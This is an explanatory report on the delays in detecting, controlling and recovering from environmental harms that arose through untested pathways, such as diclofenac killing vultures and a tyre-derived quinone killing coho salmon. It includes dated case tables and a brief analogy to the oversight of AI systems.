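# How long harms through unforeseen physical pathways take to detect and stop

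## What counts as harm through an unwatched pathway, and how its delay is dated

Some products do their worst damage by a route that nobody tested before launch or measured afterwards. A painkiller for cattle killed vultures, a chemical in car tyres killed salmon, and refrigerants thinned the ozone layer. Years or decades usually pass before anyone connects such damage with the product. An authority then needs more time to stop it, and the environment takes time to recover. Researchers in environmental policy and drug safety have measured these delays, but they measure between different events, so the delay for the same case can be three years or thirty-two.

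AI systems increasingly act on the world with little human involvement, and their actions may also have physical effects that nobody foresaw. Much like a chemicals regulator, the *overseer* of such a system (the person or system that approves, scores or stops its actions) can check only the routes to harm that someone has listed.

### An invented case

Suppose a company starts selling an additive that keeps limescale out of factory cooling pipes. Before the launch, its toxicologists test it on rats, water fleas and rainbow trout, and find nothing alarming at the concentrations factories will discharge. But in the river, sunlight splits the molecule, and one of the fragments stops the eggs of the bullhead, a small fish that lives under stones, from hatching. Nobody tests bullheads, and the fragment goes unmeasured because nobody knows it exists.

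The route from the discharge pipe to the dead eggs is a *pathway*, the chain of physical causes that leads from an action or product to a harm. It is an *unmodelled pathway* because the people responsible (the company, and the ministry that licensed the additive) have not included it in their tests, measurements or rules. The loss of the fish is a *side effect*, a result of an action that was no part of its goal, because the company was trying to keep its pipes clean, not to harm the fish.

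The story then runs as follows.

| Year | Event | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factories across the country begin to use the additive | Deployment |
| 2 | Bullhead eggs begin to fail; nobody notices | |
| 6 | A chemist reports that sunlight turns the additive into something resembling known egg poisons | Early warning |
| 9 | A river warden notes that young bullheads have vanished below a paper mill | First signal |
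| 17 | A university team finds the fragment in the river and shows that it stops the eggs from hatching | Attribution |
| 21 | A national panel of experts accepts the finding | |
| 24 | The ministry bans the additive | Control |
| 38 | A treaty extends the ban to all countries | |
| 45 | Bullheads in the first country are back near their old numbers | Recovery |

*Deployment* is the start of wide use, so years when the additive existed only in a laboratory do not count. The *first signal* is the earliest recorded observation of the harm, whether or not anyone knew the cause, so the warden's entry counts even though the warden blamed a hard winter. *Attribution* is the finding that ties the harm to its cause. *Control* is the first binding measure that ends most of the exposure in the place concerned. *Recovery* is the point when the damage there has largely reversed.

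The lags are the intervals between these dates. The *detection lag* runs from deployment to attribution (17 years in this case), the *control lag* from attribution to control (seven years), and the *recovery lag* from control to recovery (21 years). The first signal divides the detection lag into nine years without any record of the harm and eight years with a record but no explanation. These two periods are worth separating because more monitoring would shorten the first but do little to shorten the second.

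The chemist's paper was an *early warning*, which is separate from this sequence. An early warning is a published, evidence-based reason to expect harm, and it may come from theory, before there is any harm to see. The chemist, for example, had never looked at a bullhead egg. Theory also came first with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that thin the ozone layer. Bowles (2022), in *Examining the utility of existing chemical hazard paradigms*, recounts that chemists published the mechanism in 1974, eleven years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

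A ministry that banned the additive in year 6 would have acted on an inference that could have been wrong. If the fragment had turned out to break down within minutes in real river water, the ban would have been a *false alarm*, a restriction on something that later proves harmless or much less harmful than feared. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), apply a stricter test. Regulators must have imposed a measure, and later evidence must show with "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the suspected risk was absent. Of the 88 alleged false alarms they gathered, four passed. In about a third of the 88, the evidence was still too thin or too disputed to settle the matter, so four is better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

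### Known hazards and unknown routes

The response to a harmful product is sometimes slow because people know the hazard and tolerate it, not because the pathway was unmodelled. Leaded petrol is the standard example. According to the *Global Sustainable Development Report 2015* from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), scientists at a US government conference warned of "insidious" health effects as early as 1925. Companies sold the fuel for decades afterwards. Commercial interest explains much of that delay, and a better toxicity test would probably have shortened it very little.

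In other cases, people know about a hazard but not the pathway through which it causes harm. Bowles notes that people had known since ancient times that mercury was toxic, yet when it poisoned people around Minamata in Japan, investigators first suspected an infection. The symptoms differed from those of ordinary mercury poisoning, and medical opinion held that toxic chemicals do not cross the placenta. No one yet understood biomagnification, in which a substance becomes more concentrated at each step of a food chain.

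With CFCs, people knew neither the hazard nor the route. Refrigerator manufacturers adopted CFCs in the 1930s because they hardly react with anything and have very low acute toxicity, which made them look ideal by the tests of the day. The invented additive falls in the same category. From here on, this report covers cases in which the route was unknown, whether or not the hazard was known, and uses leaded petrol and similar cases only for comparison.

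This division differs from the most common one in the literature on precaution. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) distinguishes "risk", where people know both the possible impacts and their probabilities, from "uncertainty", where they know only the impacts, and "ignorance", where they know neither. CFCs before 1974 are one of its examples of ignorance. Minamata doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. People knew what mercury does to a body, and most experts would presumably have put the chance of its reaching an unborn child through fish near zero if anyone had asked. They didn't know the route, and the agency's table has no separate category for that.

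The table does date each state of knowledge, which is useful because one substance can be in two states at once. Elsewhere in the same volume, the European Environment Agency records that a British factory inspector described the "evil effects" of asbestos dust in 1898. Yet the agency classes mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as unknown before 1959. Asbestos was therefore a known hazard by one pathway and an unsuspected one by another for sixty years, so "unmodelled" describes a pathway at a given date, not a substance.

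### Delay in nature and delay in society

People can shorten some of these delays but can do little about others. Karlsson and Gilek (2019), in *Mind the gap*, note that delay in natural processes, such as the persistence of a chemical or the slow release of nutrients from sediment, is seldom governable in itself, unlike delay in the governing institutions. Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi (2025), in *Time lags in environmental governance*, provide a scheme for separating the two. They take a framework that environmental researchers have used since the 1990s, which divides a problem into driver, pressure, state, impact and response, and add the time that passes between the stages. For the additive, the driver is industry's demand for clean pipes, the pressure is the discharge into rivers, the state is the concentration of the fragment in the water, the impact is the loss of fish, and the response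 is the ban.

| Lag | Runs from | Runs to | Lies in | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver lag | Driver | Pressure | Society | From the demand for clean pipes to the first discharge |
| Initial lag | Onset of pressure | Observed impact | Nature | Years 0 to 9 |
| Response lag | Impact | Response | Society | Years 9 to 24 |
| Implementation lag | Response | The other stages, such as lower pressure | Society | Years 24 to 26, while factories use up their stocks |
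| Feedback lag | Lower pressure | Better state and impact | Nature | Years 26 to 45 |

The detection lag thus covers the whole initial lag and the first eight years of the response lag, and the control lag covers the rest. The recovery lag combines an implementation lag in society with a feedback lag in nature.

The division between natural and social delay is less clear than it looks in the table. Hocherman and colleagues end the initial lag at the *observed* impact, which depends on someone looking. In the invented river, the eggs began to fail in year 2, so chemistry and biology account for only two of the nine years that the scheme assigns to nature. For the other seven, the eggs were failing and nobody checked. When a pathway is unmodelled, this part of the delay needs the most care, because it is easy to attribute to nature even though a routine fish count might have removed most of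 it.

The detection lag can also include political delay. Karlsson and Gilek stress that delays occur in both science and policy, often at the same time, and that each influences the other. If the ministry had refused the university team a grant in year 12, attribution would have come later, and the added delay would have looked like slow science.

The scheme also covers responses to early warnings. Hocherman and colleagues describe a "shift-left", in which the response follows the pressure without waiting for the impact. They give as an example the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious threat before they have full proof. A ban in year 6, based on the chemist's paper alone, would have been a shift-left.

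### Where the clock starts and stops

How slow was the ministry? Everyone can agree on every date in the story and still disagree about that.

| Clock starts at | Years to the national ban | Years to the worldwide ban |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning (year 6) | 18 | 32 |
| First signal (year 9) | 15 | 29 |
| Attribution (year 17) | 7 | 21 |
| Expert agreement (year 21) | 3 | 17 |

A critic of the ministry will quote a delay of 32 years, while its lawyers will quote three. Published figures vary for the same reason. UN DESA praises the world for acting on ozone "merely 13 years" after the original hypothesis. That is correct if the delay is counted from the 1974 theory to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, but it is about half a century if counted from the spread of CFCs in the 1930s.

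Measuring delay from the date of expert agreement is less objective than it sounds, because that date depends on how much proof the experts require. UN DESA uses a similar marker, "scientific confidence in causality", for the end of what it calls the science lag, but says this confidence is a case-by-case judgement that takes in the consequences of being wrong. The European Environment Agency describes standards of proof ranging from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt", and calls the choice among them a political decision. A panel considering an expensive ban may ask for more proof and so reach agreement later.

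The date of attribution is therefore the date of the first published finding that tied the harm to its cause and that later work upheld. Where wider agreement came much later, it is dated separately. The finding need not explain the mechanism. John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a London water pump in 1854, and the authorities removed the handle the next day. Most medical experts rejected Snow's theory, according to the European Environment Agency, and Robert Koch did not announce the bacterium until 1884. If attribution required a known mechanism, it would be dated thirty years after the measure it prompted. The rule relies on hindsight to identify which early finding would hold, so it tends to make scientists look a little quicker, and regulators a little slower, than they seemed at the time.

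Publication matters because companies sometimes know more than they release. According to research cited by Hocherman and colleagues, manufacturers of the stain- and water-repellent chemicals known as PFAS had found evidence of harm to health by the early 1970s and kept it from the public. The firms therefore knew of the hazard while the pathway was still unmodelled for everyone else. An internal finding like this should be noted beside the date of attribution, but does not replace it.

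The most carefully worked model for the remaining dates comes from medicine. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, dated each product's launch, first reported reaction and first withdrawal. Where they could find no launch date, they used the first reported use in humans. Where an article pointed to an older report of the reaction, they used the older report. The same rule suits the first signal, so its date tends to move earlier as historians find older reports. This does not change the detection lag, which ends at attribution. Medicines are an imperfect guide because doctors and regulators expect side effects in patients and have channels for reporting them, while no such expectation or channels existed for the bullhead.

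Withdrawal dates also depend on the place. Only 43 of the 462 products left the market worldwide, and 179 did so in a single country, so most have no worldwide date. Withdrawals can also be reversed. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, according to *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015). This report therefore dates control to the year when an authority first adopts the binding measure in the place where the harm occurred, and notes any reversal. A company's voluntary exit does not qualify, because nothing prevents a return, though Onakpoya and colleagues do count such exits as withdrawals.

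Recovery has to be measured in the same place as control. Counting from the treaty of year 38 to the bullheads' return in year 45 would give a recovery lag of seven years, but the rivers in question took 21 years to recover. For ozone, the place is the whole atmosphere, so a ban in one country does not count as control, however early it comes.

Control sometimes comes before attribution, in which case the control lag can be reported as negative. After French oyster beds collapsed, the government restricted a boat paint in 1982 while the evidence on the cause was, in UN DESA's account, "far from certain". Among the 462 medicines, the median time was eight years from launch to first reported reaction and six years from that report to first withdrawal, but 18 years from launch to first withdrawal. These medians do not add up because the intervals are heavily skewed, although the lags within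 any single case do.

If recovery has not yet happened, the years since control are only a lower bound on the recovery lag. A harm that nobody has yet traced to its cause has no detection lag to record, so any list of dated cases will omit some of the slowest.

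## How long the recorded cases took

In nine well-documented cases of harm through an unmodelled pathway, researchers took a median of 27 years from deployment to find the cause. Authorities then took a median of two years to control it. Both figures depend on the rules used to date events, and the first also depends heavily on the choice of cases.

### Ten cases on the same rules

PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls) are oily liquids that manufacturers put in electrical equipment. Tributyltin kept barnacles off boats. 6PPD-quinone forms when ozone reacts with 6PPD, a tyre preservative. PFOA is one of the best-studied PFAS. Doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage, and it caused cancer in some of their daughters. At Minamata, a chemical factory discharged methylmercury into the bay.

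Each row of the table covers one harm in one place, so the DDT row is about birds of prey in the United States, not Britain. Where the start of wide use is uncertain, the row starts from the first commercial sale or industrial use, which probably makes some detection lags a few years too long. A dagger marks a date that is open to dispute, and a plus sign marks a lag still running in 2026. The last row, on leaded petrol, is only for comparison.

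| Harm and place | Deployment | First signal | Attribution | Control | Recovery | Detection lag | Control lag | Recovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-damaging gases, whole atmosphere | c. 1931 | 1985 | 1985† | 1987† | Not yet | 54 | 2 | 39+ |
| PCBs and seals, Swedish Baltic coast | c. 1929 | c. 1973 | 1976† | 1972† | c. 2000† | 47 | −4 | 28 |
| DDT and birds of prey, United States | 1945 | c. 1947 | 1968 | 1972 | 1999† | 23 | 4 | 27 |
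| Tributyltin and oysters, France | c. 1965 | c. 1976 | 1983† | 1982 | c. 1985 | 18 | −1 | 3 |
| Diclofenac and vultures, India | c. 1994 | c. 1997 | 2004 | 2006 | Not yet | 10 | 2 | 20+ |
| 6PPD-quinone and coho salmon, US Pacific Northwest | c. 1965 | c. 1987 | 2020 | None yet | – | 55 | 6+ | – |
| Methylmercury, Minamata | 1932 | 1954† | 1959† | 1969† | 1997† | 27 | 10 | 28 |
| PFAS (PFOA in drinking water), United States | 1951 | c. 1970† | 2012† | 2024† | Not yet | 61 | 12 | 2+ |
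| Diethylstilbestrol and daughters' cancers, United States | 1947 | 1970 | 1971 | 1971 | Not yet | 24 | 0 | 55+ |
| *Leaded petrol and children, United States* | 1923 | 1965† | 1979† | 1985 | c. 1991 | 56 | 6 | 6 |

Minamata has three candidate dates for attribution. UN DESA lists a 1957 report that blamed fish contaminated with a heavy metal, and proof of the causal link in 1968. The table uses 1959, when researchers at Kumamoto University became the first to identify the right cause, organic mercury. The date of control is also arguable, because the factory stopped the process voluntarily in 1968 and binding limits on its effluent followed in 1969. The recovery date is the year the prefecture declared the bay's fish safe to eat. It does not cover the patients, most of whom never recovered.

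For PCBs, UN DESA dates scientific confidence to 1969, when the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen published remarkably high concentrations in Baltic wildlife. This table uses 1976, when studies linked PCBs to blocked wombs in seals, because a high concentration is not in itself a harm. By that date, Sweden acted four years before attribution, on what amounted to an early warning. A table of harms to people would use an earlier date. Guardans counts the 1968 Yusho poisoning in Japan, which involved PCBs, among the accidents that left no doubt about the danger of such compounds.

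Two dates in the ozone row are debatable. The 1985 paper that reported the hole already attributed it to chlorine, but the measurements that confirmed this came in 1987. The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve CFC output. Its parties agreed on a full phase-out in 1990, so a stricter definition of control would add three years to the control lag.

The first signal about PFOA came from inside the companies that made it, in evidence that Hocherman and colleagues date to the late 1960s and early 1970s. Attribution came later, when a panel of epidemiologists set up under a court settlement reported probable links to kidney cancer and other diseases. Hocherman and colleagues cite a lag of 60 years between the manufacturers' evidence and drinking-water guidelines, but their dates give slightly less. The binding US limit came in 2024, 54 years after 1970, and water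 utilities still have years to comply.

The leaded petrol row differs from UN DESA's account, which says that clinical studies had proved the additive toxic to humans by 1969. UN DESA cites a study called *Acute Tetraethyllead Poisoning*, so that evidence concerns heavy exposure to the additive itself. The harm that mattered for the public was slow damage to children from exhaust. The usual landmark for detecting that damage is a 1979 study by the American psychiatrist Herbert Needleman, which found lower intelligence scores in children with more lead in their teeth.

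### What the dates add up to

Without leaded petrol, the detection lags run from 10 to 61 years. The control lags run from minus four to 12 years, and the 6PPD-quinone case, which has no control yet, cannot change their median. From deployment to control, the median is 37 years and the range is 12 to 73. (As with the 462 medicines, the medians of the stages do not add up.)

Finding the cause therefore took much longer than acting on it, at least within the affected country. Most of the detection lag usually passed before anyone had recorded anything wrong. The median time was 22 years from deployment to the first signal and seven years from the first signal to attribution, but the cases varied widely. American birdwatchers noticed trouble within about two years of DDT going on sale, but explaining it took two more decades. With diethylstilbestrol, the first sign appeared after 23 years, and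 doctors found the cause within a year.

The median detection lag of 27 years would change substantially if one case were redated or added. If attribution meant the first proof that officials accepted, rather than the first correct finding, Minamata's attribution date would move to 1968, and because Minamata is the middle case, the median would rise to 36 years. Adding leaded petrol to the original nine cases would instead raise it to 37. The median shifts this much because five of the nine lags are 27 years or less and the other four are 47 or more, so "two to six decades, sometimes less" describes the detection lags better than any single figure.

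The control lag depends even more on its definition. Six of the nine harms later came under worldwide treaties: ozone-damaging gases, PCBs, DDT, tributyltin, mercury and PFOA. By the table's dates, their median control lag is three years. If control meant the adoption of the relevant treaty, the median would be 21.5 years and the longest lag 54 years. The same six cases could therefore be used to argue that governments respond quickly once they know the cause, or that they take a generation.

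### What other compilations measured

Other researchers have collected such cases, and people often quote their figures without defining them. The most quoted figures come from the UN. Hocherman and colleagues summarise them as the time from first scientific publication to global action: 13 years for ozone, 55 to 58 years for PCBs, DDT and mercury, and up to a century for climate change.

The original is a chart of nine issues in UN DESA's report. Staff of the UN Environment Programme drew it up with David Gee, an editor of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* volumes. They relied largely on those volumes, so the chart is not independent evidence that the agency's cases are typical. It divides each delay into three stages. The scientific stage ends with confidence in the cause, the policy stage runs from national to global action, and the impact stage ends when the risk is very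 low. The chart leaves out the years between deployment and the first warning, which makes the delays look shorter than they were, especially in the ozone case.

The endnotes to the chart give the dates behind the other figures.

| Issue | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs | 1937: results presented at a meeting with manufacturers and health officials | 1995: declaration on a global programme of action | 58 |
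| DDT | 1949: journal article on possible hazards | 2004: treaty enters into force | 55 |
| Mercury | 1957: report on poisoned fish at Minamata | 2013: countries sign a treaty | 56 |

The three periods are similar in length, but each ends with a different kind of event. The Stockholm Convention, which governments adopted in 2001, covers both PCBs and DDT. If every row ended with the adoption of a binding treaty, PCBs would take 64 years and DDT 52, while mercury would stay at 56. The starting points also differ, because the 1937 and 1949 entries are warnings about possible or early harm, while the 1957 entry followed an outbreak that was already under way. The chart also doesn't show how fast the affected country responded. For mercury, the first national action it lists is by the British Food Standards Agency in 2004, decades after Japan had acted at Minamata.

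The figure of 14 years comes from a very different method. *Epistemology of Contaminants of Emerging Concern and Literature Meta-analysis*, published by Halden early in 2014, used the number of scientific publications as a proxy for concern. Halden picked 12 contaminants, including DDT, the antibacterial triclosan and microplastics, and counted the papers on each, more than 143,000 in all. A contaminant's emergence began when its annual count rose above the earlier baseline. To qualify, it needed at least seven years of earlier data, then at least four annual increases within five years, with growth averaging 17 per cent or more a year. Emergence ended in the year with the most papers. Ten of the 12 had already peaked, and their rise took 14.1 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The decline to a new baseline took 14.5 years on average, but only three substances were included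 in that figure.

Papers on a chemical do not necessarily peak when a harm is traced to it or brought under control. Papers on DDT did peak in 1972, the year of the US ban, but those on the petrol additive MTBE peaked two years after California banned it in 1999. For NDMA, a carcinogen that can form when waterworks disinfect drinking water, Halden found no apparent connection between regulation and publishing. The measure also starts late. Triclocarban, another antibacterial, went unnoticed as a pollutant for almost half a century, and those years do not count towards its emergence because almost nobody was writing about it. Fourteen years is thus a fair estimate of how long researchers in a field take to mobilise once they have begun to worry, but it would be much too low as an estimate of how long a harm goes unexplained.

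Halden called the 12 contaminants a "convenience sample". The substances had to matter for public health, differ in their chemistry and together cover at least four decades. All had also received a lot of attention from journals and the news media. The comparison with regulation covers only US law.

A chart in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, 2026) most closely matches the definitions used in the table. It separates the first signal, the identification of the cause and the regulatory response for pesticides and birds, tributyltin and molluscs, diclofenac and vultures, and 6PPD-quinone and salmon. The delays range from years to several decades, and Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci call their dates "indicative". The delays are not counted from deployment, so this chart too leaves out the years between deployment and the first signal.

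Their tributyltin case also shows that the measured delay depends on which harmed species is considered. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci write that France's 1982 restriction came more than a decade after the first reports of harm. Those reports described female sea snails growing male organs. But France acted to protect its oysters, which had been in obvious trouble for only about six years.

DDT appears in all these compilations, which makes it a convenient test of how much the definitions matter.

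| Count | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | 1961: publications take off | 1972: publications peak | 11 |
| Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci | Late 1940s: birds of prey decline | 1972: US ban | About 25 |
| Table of ten cases | 1945: sale to the public | 1972: US ban | 27 |
| UN DESA | 1949: early warning | 2004: treaty in force | 55 |

The third row shows how long birds were exposed in the United States. The 11 years in the first row is not a mistake, but it would badly mislead anyone looking for that duration.

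### Which cases are missing

The two *Late lessons* volumes from the European Environment Agency are the richest source of dated cases. The first (2001) has 14 case studies, and the second (2013) has about 20 more. The agency asked specialists in each hazard to date the early warnings, analyse how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs. Seven of the ten cases in the table have chapters in these volumes; the exceptions are diclofenac, 6PPD-quinone and PFAS.

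This method works well for reconstructing a history but not for drawing a sample. A specialist asked to find the earliest warning about a substance already known to be harmful will usually find one. The archives also hold warnings about substances that turned out to be safe, but the specialists had no reason to look for those. Such chapters can therefore show how long people took to act on a correct warning, but not how often warnings of the same quality were correct.

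The record also includes only harms that someone has discovered, which distorts the recent cases most. A product that went on sale in 2000 can appear in a list drawn up in 2026 only if someone traced its harm within 26 years. Five of the nine detection lags in the table are longer than that. If the product's harm takes as long to detect as that of CFCs or PFOA, it is missing from every collection, and the recent cases that do appear are those detected quickly. Diclofenac has the latest deployment and the shortest detection lag in the table. That could mean scientists now detect harms faster, but the same pattern would appear even if they didn't.

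Detection also depends on which species is harmed. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci argue that people usually detect environmental harm only when it is severe and widespread and affects a species they notice or value. Dead vultures are easy to notice, but most species have no scientific name, and one could disappear without anyone knowing. A list of discovered harms therefore over-represents harms to people and to large, visible animals, and probably understates the typical detection lag for everything else.

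The recorded cases are also biased in the other direction, toward slow responses. If a manufacturer had withdrawn a product after two years because a routine check found dead fish, few historians would have written a chapter about it. Collections with "late" in the title are also unlikely to include many prompt responses. Counting quick catches would lower the medians and counting undiscovered harms would raise them, but nobody knows how many there are of either. The medians describe famous cases and are not a forecast for the next product.

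Leaving out unfinished cases would also be a mistake, above all for recovery, because it would exclude the slowest ones. The four completed recoveries among the nine cases took between three and 28 years. Ozone recovery has already taken 39 years. UN DESA expects ozone in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica to return to its pre-1980 level between about 2060 and 2075, which would make the recovery lag 73 to 88 years.

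Andrew Maynard, a scientist who studies the risks of new technologies, has raised the more basic objection that the *Late lessons* approach, by collecting failures, cannot show how often regulators were right. The collection would contain the same thirty-odd disasters even if regulators had judged thousands of other products correctly, so readers can't conclude from it that regulators nearly always act too late.

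The editors of the 2001 volume had anticipated part of this problem. They acknowledged that all their cases were hazards that people had wrongly thought safe. They invited industry representatives to submit examples of the opposite error, needless restrictions, but reported that no suitable ones emerged. The 2013 volume then included the study of 88 alleged false alarms, of which four were confirmed as false alarms. This is a serious answer to the charge that precaution mostly produces needless bans, but a simple tally shows that it does not answer Maynard's objection.

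| | Harmful | Harmless, or much less harmful than feared |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorities allowed it** | The *Late lessons* cases | Hardly anyone counts these |
| **Authorities restricted it in time** | No systematic count | The false-alarm study |

To work out how often regulators were right, someone would also have to count the products they rightly allowed and those they rightly stopped, which neither project covers.

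The first of these is probably enormous, but its size is unknown. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci put the number of registered chemicals worldwide at about 350,000, and researchers have conclusively tied relatively few of them to harm in wildlife. Nobody has looked for such harm from most of the rest, so they call it "untenable" to conclude that those chemicals are harmless and that regulation works well. They cite an estimate that toxicity data for aquatic life exist for only 11 per cent of the chemicals registered in the European Union.

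## How substances reached victims that no test covered

A chemical with a complete set of test results can still do serious harm, because the tests cover very little. For effects on wildlife, Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci write, a complete set often means tests on one species of fish, one invertebrate and one plant. From these, regulators estimate a concentration that should be safe for all other species. Such tests did not cover the harm done by diclofenac, 6PPD-quinone and tributyltin. Diclofenac reached vultures by a route that nobody had considered, 6PPD-quinone forms only after a tyre additive is exposed to air, and tributyltin stops sea snails from breeding, even at concentrations far too low to kill them.

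### A cattle drug and the birds that ate the cattle

The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy introduced diclofenac, a painkiller for people, in 1973. Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, trace its arrival on Indian farms to the expiry of a patent in the early 1990s. Indian firms began selling generic versions, and by 1996 an injection cost less than half its 1991 price. Farmers used the drug widely on livestock from 1994. It did not harm the cattle, and doctors had prescribed it to people for two decades.

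When a cow died, its owner usually left the carcass in the open. Hindus do not eat cows, and Muslims do not eat animals that died without halal slaughter, so the meat had no buyers. Vultures ate the carcass. India may have had more than 50 million of them, and a flock could reduce a cow to bones within 40 minutes. If the farmer had treated the cow with diclofenac shortly before it died, the flesh still contained the drug.

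In 1996, field workers at Keoladeo National Park found only half of the 353 nesting pairs of vultures recorded there in 1984. When Vibhu Prakash of the Bombay Natural History Society told colleagues about the losses, several had seen the same thing but had thought it was limited to their own sites. People suspected a new disease, pesticides, or deliberate poisoning by Western countries. In 1999, the journal *Pesticide Outlook* was about to publish a paper that blamed pesticide residues. According to Chemistry World's *Researchers blame bird deaths on vet drug*, the paper never appeared because a virus by then seemed the more likely cause.

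In Pakistan, Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues examined 259 dead white-backed vultures for *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (2004) and found that 85 per cent had uric acid deposits on their internal organs. This condition, called visceral gout, usually means that a bird's kidneys have failed. The team studied 42 of the freshest carcasses in detail. Most of the birds with gout had been well fed, their kidney damage was sudden, and they showed no consistent sign of infection. These findings suggested poisoning, but tests for heavy metals, pesticides and known kidney viruses did not reveal the cause.

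The team then looked at what the vultures had been eating. They surveyed 74 vets and drug sellers to find out which livestock drugs damage kidneys and pass through the gut into the blood, and diclofenac was the only one. They then tested kidneys from 25 vultures with kidney failure and 13 other birds, and found diclofenac in all 25 of those vultures and in none of the other birds.

Experiments on captive birds confirmed the cause. Two vultures given the label dose for mammals died, as did one of two given a tenth of that dose, all within 58 hours. The team then fed 20 vultures meat from buffalo or goats treated with the drug. Thirteen died with the same kidney damage as the wild birds, while all six vultures that ate meat without the drug survived. One of the dead had consumed only 0.007 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight, less than a three-hundredth of the label dose.

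Diclofenac does not build up in the body, and the team detected no residue in surviving birds. But farmers kept supplying new contaminated carcasses. Later in 2004, *Diclofenac poisoning is widespread in declining vulture populations across the Indian subcontinent* extended the finding to India and Nepal. By 2007, India's white-backed vultures had fallen to 0.1 per cent of their numbers in the early 1990s, and two related species together had fallen to 3.2 per cent, according to road counts cited in *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed*.

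India, Nepal and Pakistan banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006, and Bangladesh followed in 2010. Some farmers then treated livestock with vials meant for people, so India limited human diclofenac injections to single-dose vials in 2015. Two alternative painkillers, ketoprofen and nimesulide, also kill vultures, and the body quickly converts a third, aceclofenac, into diclofenac. Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500000 people dying* (2024) reports that India has since banned several more painkillers for livestock, but that undercover checks still find banned drugs on sale.

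### What the loss of the vultures did to people

Without vultures, carcasses lay rotting or ended up in rivers. Dogs and rats ate some of the flesh, but they leave much of it behind and spread diseases such as rabies. Frank and Sudarshan studied whether more people died as a result.

The study used maps of each species' range because nobody had counted vultures district by district before the collapse. It ranked districts by how much of their area lay within the ranges of the affected vultures and classed the top two-thirds as highly suitable. It then compared the change in human death rates after 1994 in those districts with the change in the remaining third. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as better hospitals, and any trend common to both. It assumes that death rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel if the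 vultures had lived, as they did from 1988 to 1993.

Frank and Sudarshan's preferred estimate for 2000 to 2005 is 0.48 extra deaths a year per 1,000 people in the highly suitable districts, or 4.7 per cent of the earlier national death rate of 10.2 per 1,000. They convert this into 104,386 extra deaths a year, which is that rate applied to about 217 million people, roughly half the population of the sampled districts. At $665,000 per life, they value the loss at $69.4 billion a year.

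The estimate has a standard error of 0.16, which, taken at face value, gives a 95 per cent range of about 36,000 to 173,000 deaths a year. The choice of statistical model matters just as much. The preferred model, which allows each state to have its own trend in death rates, gives 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000. A looser model with only regional controls gives 1.26.

The main sample also includes only the 153 of 340 districts with complete records. When Frank and Sudarshan widened it to as many as 324 districts and kept the state-level controls, the estimate fell to between 0.16 and 0.26, and they could no longer rule out zero. The estimate for urban areas was more robust, at just over 0.6.

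Other evidence fits the proposed mechanism. Death rates rose more in areas with many livestock, although this difference also fades under the strictest controls. Faecal bacteria in urban water more than doubled relative to the comparison districts, and national sales of rabies vaccine climbed after 1996. The livestock census only began counting feral dogs systematically in 2012, so we can't tell from it whether their numbers rose when the vultures died. The evidence that the collapse killed people is fairly good, but the figure of 100,000 a year could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

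Diclofenac killed the birds that had protected the people who died, but did not poison the people themselves, so no test of the drug on people could have predicted any of these deaths.

### A tyre additive that turns into a poison

Manufacturers add 6PPD to tyres to stop ozone in the air from cracking the rubber. It makes up between 0.4 and 2 per cent of a tyre's mass. The 6PPD moves to the surface and reacts with ozone before the rubber can. This reaction protects the tyre as intended, but it also produces a poisonous quinone. Rain washes the quinone and particles worn from tyres off the road into streams.

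Coho salmon return from the sea to spawn in such streams. ITRC (2023), a coalition of US state regulators, reports that people around Puget Sound, near Seattle, had watched the fish die after rainstorms for about 25 years before researchers found the cause in 2020. The fish swim in circles, gape at the surface, lose their balance and die within hours. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2021) note in *A ubiquitous tire rubber–derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon* that in the most heavily built-up catchments, 40 to 90 per cent of returning fish may die before they spawn. They add that expensive work to restore creeks may have drawn salmon into poisoned water.

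Earlier research had shown that the water in these creeks chemically resembled road runoff and water in which tyre particles had soaked. Tian and colleagues therefore soaked tread from nine tyres and put young coho in the water. Nearly all died. Heating the water first, filtering it or neutralising any metals made no difference. The water contained a huge mixture of compounds, so the team repeatedly split it, tested each part on fish and kept only the parts that killed them.

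| Step | Chemical signals left |
|---|---|
| Soak tyre tread in water | More than 2,000 |
| Separate the mixture and keep the one part in ten that kills coho | About 300 |
| Repeat with two other separation materials and keep only the signals present in all three lethal parts | 7 |
| Pick out the strongest signal | 1 |

ITRC's *Effect-directed nontarget analysis identifies 6PPD-q as cause of urban runoff mortality syndrome* describes how, partway through, the team tried a shortcut by searching the lethal part for matches with 258 known tyre compounds and about 30,000 known pollutants. They identified eleven substances and tested them on coho, but none killed a fish, because the poison was not on any list.

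The last remaining signal belonged to a compound with the formula C18H22N2O2, which had never appeared in the environmental literature. The team guessed that it had formed from another chemical outdoors. Such reactions often change the number of hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a molecule but leave the carbon and nitrogen alone, so the team looked for a tyre ingredient with a similar carbon and nitrogen skeleton and found 6PPD, C18H24N2. Exposing 6PPD to ozone produced the same compound, and it killed coho within five hours.

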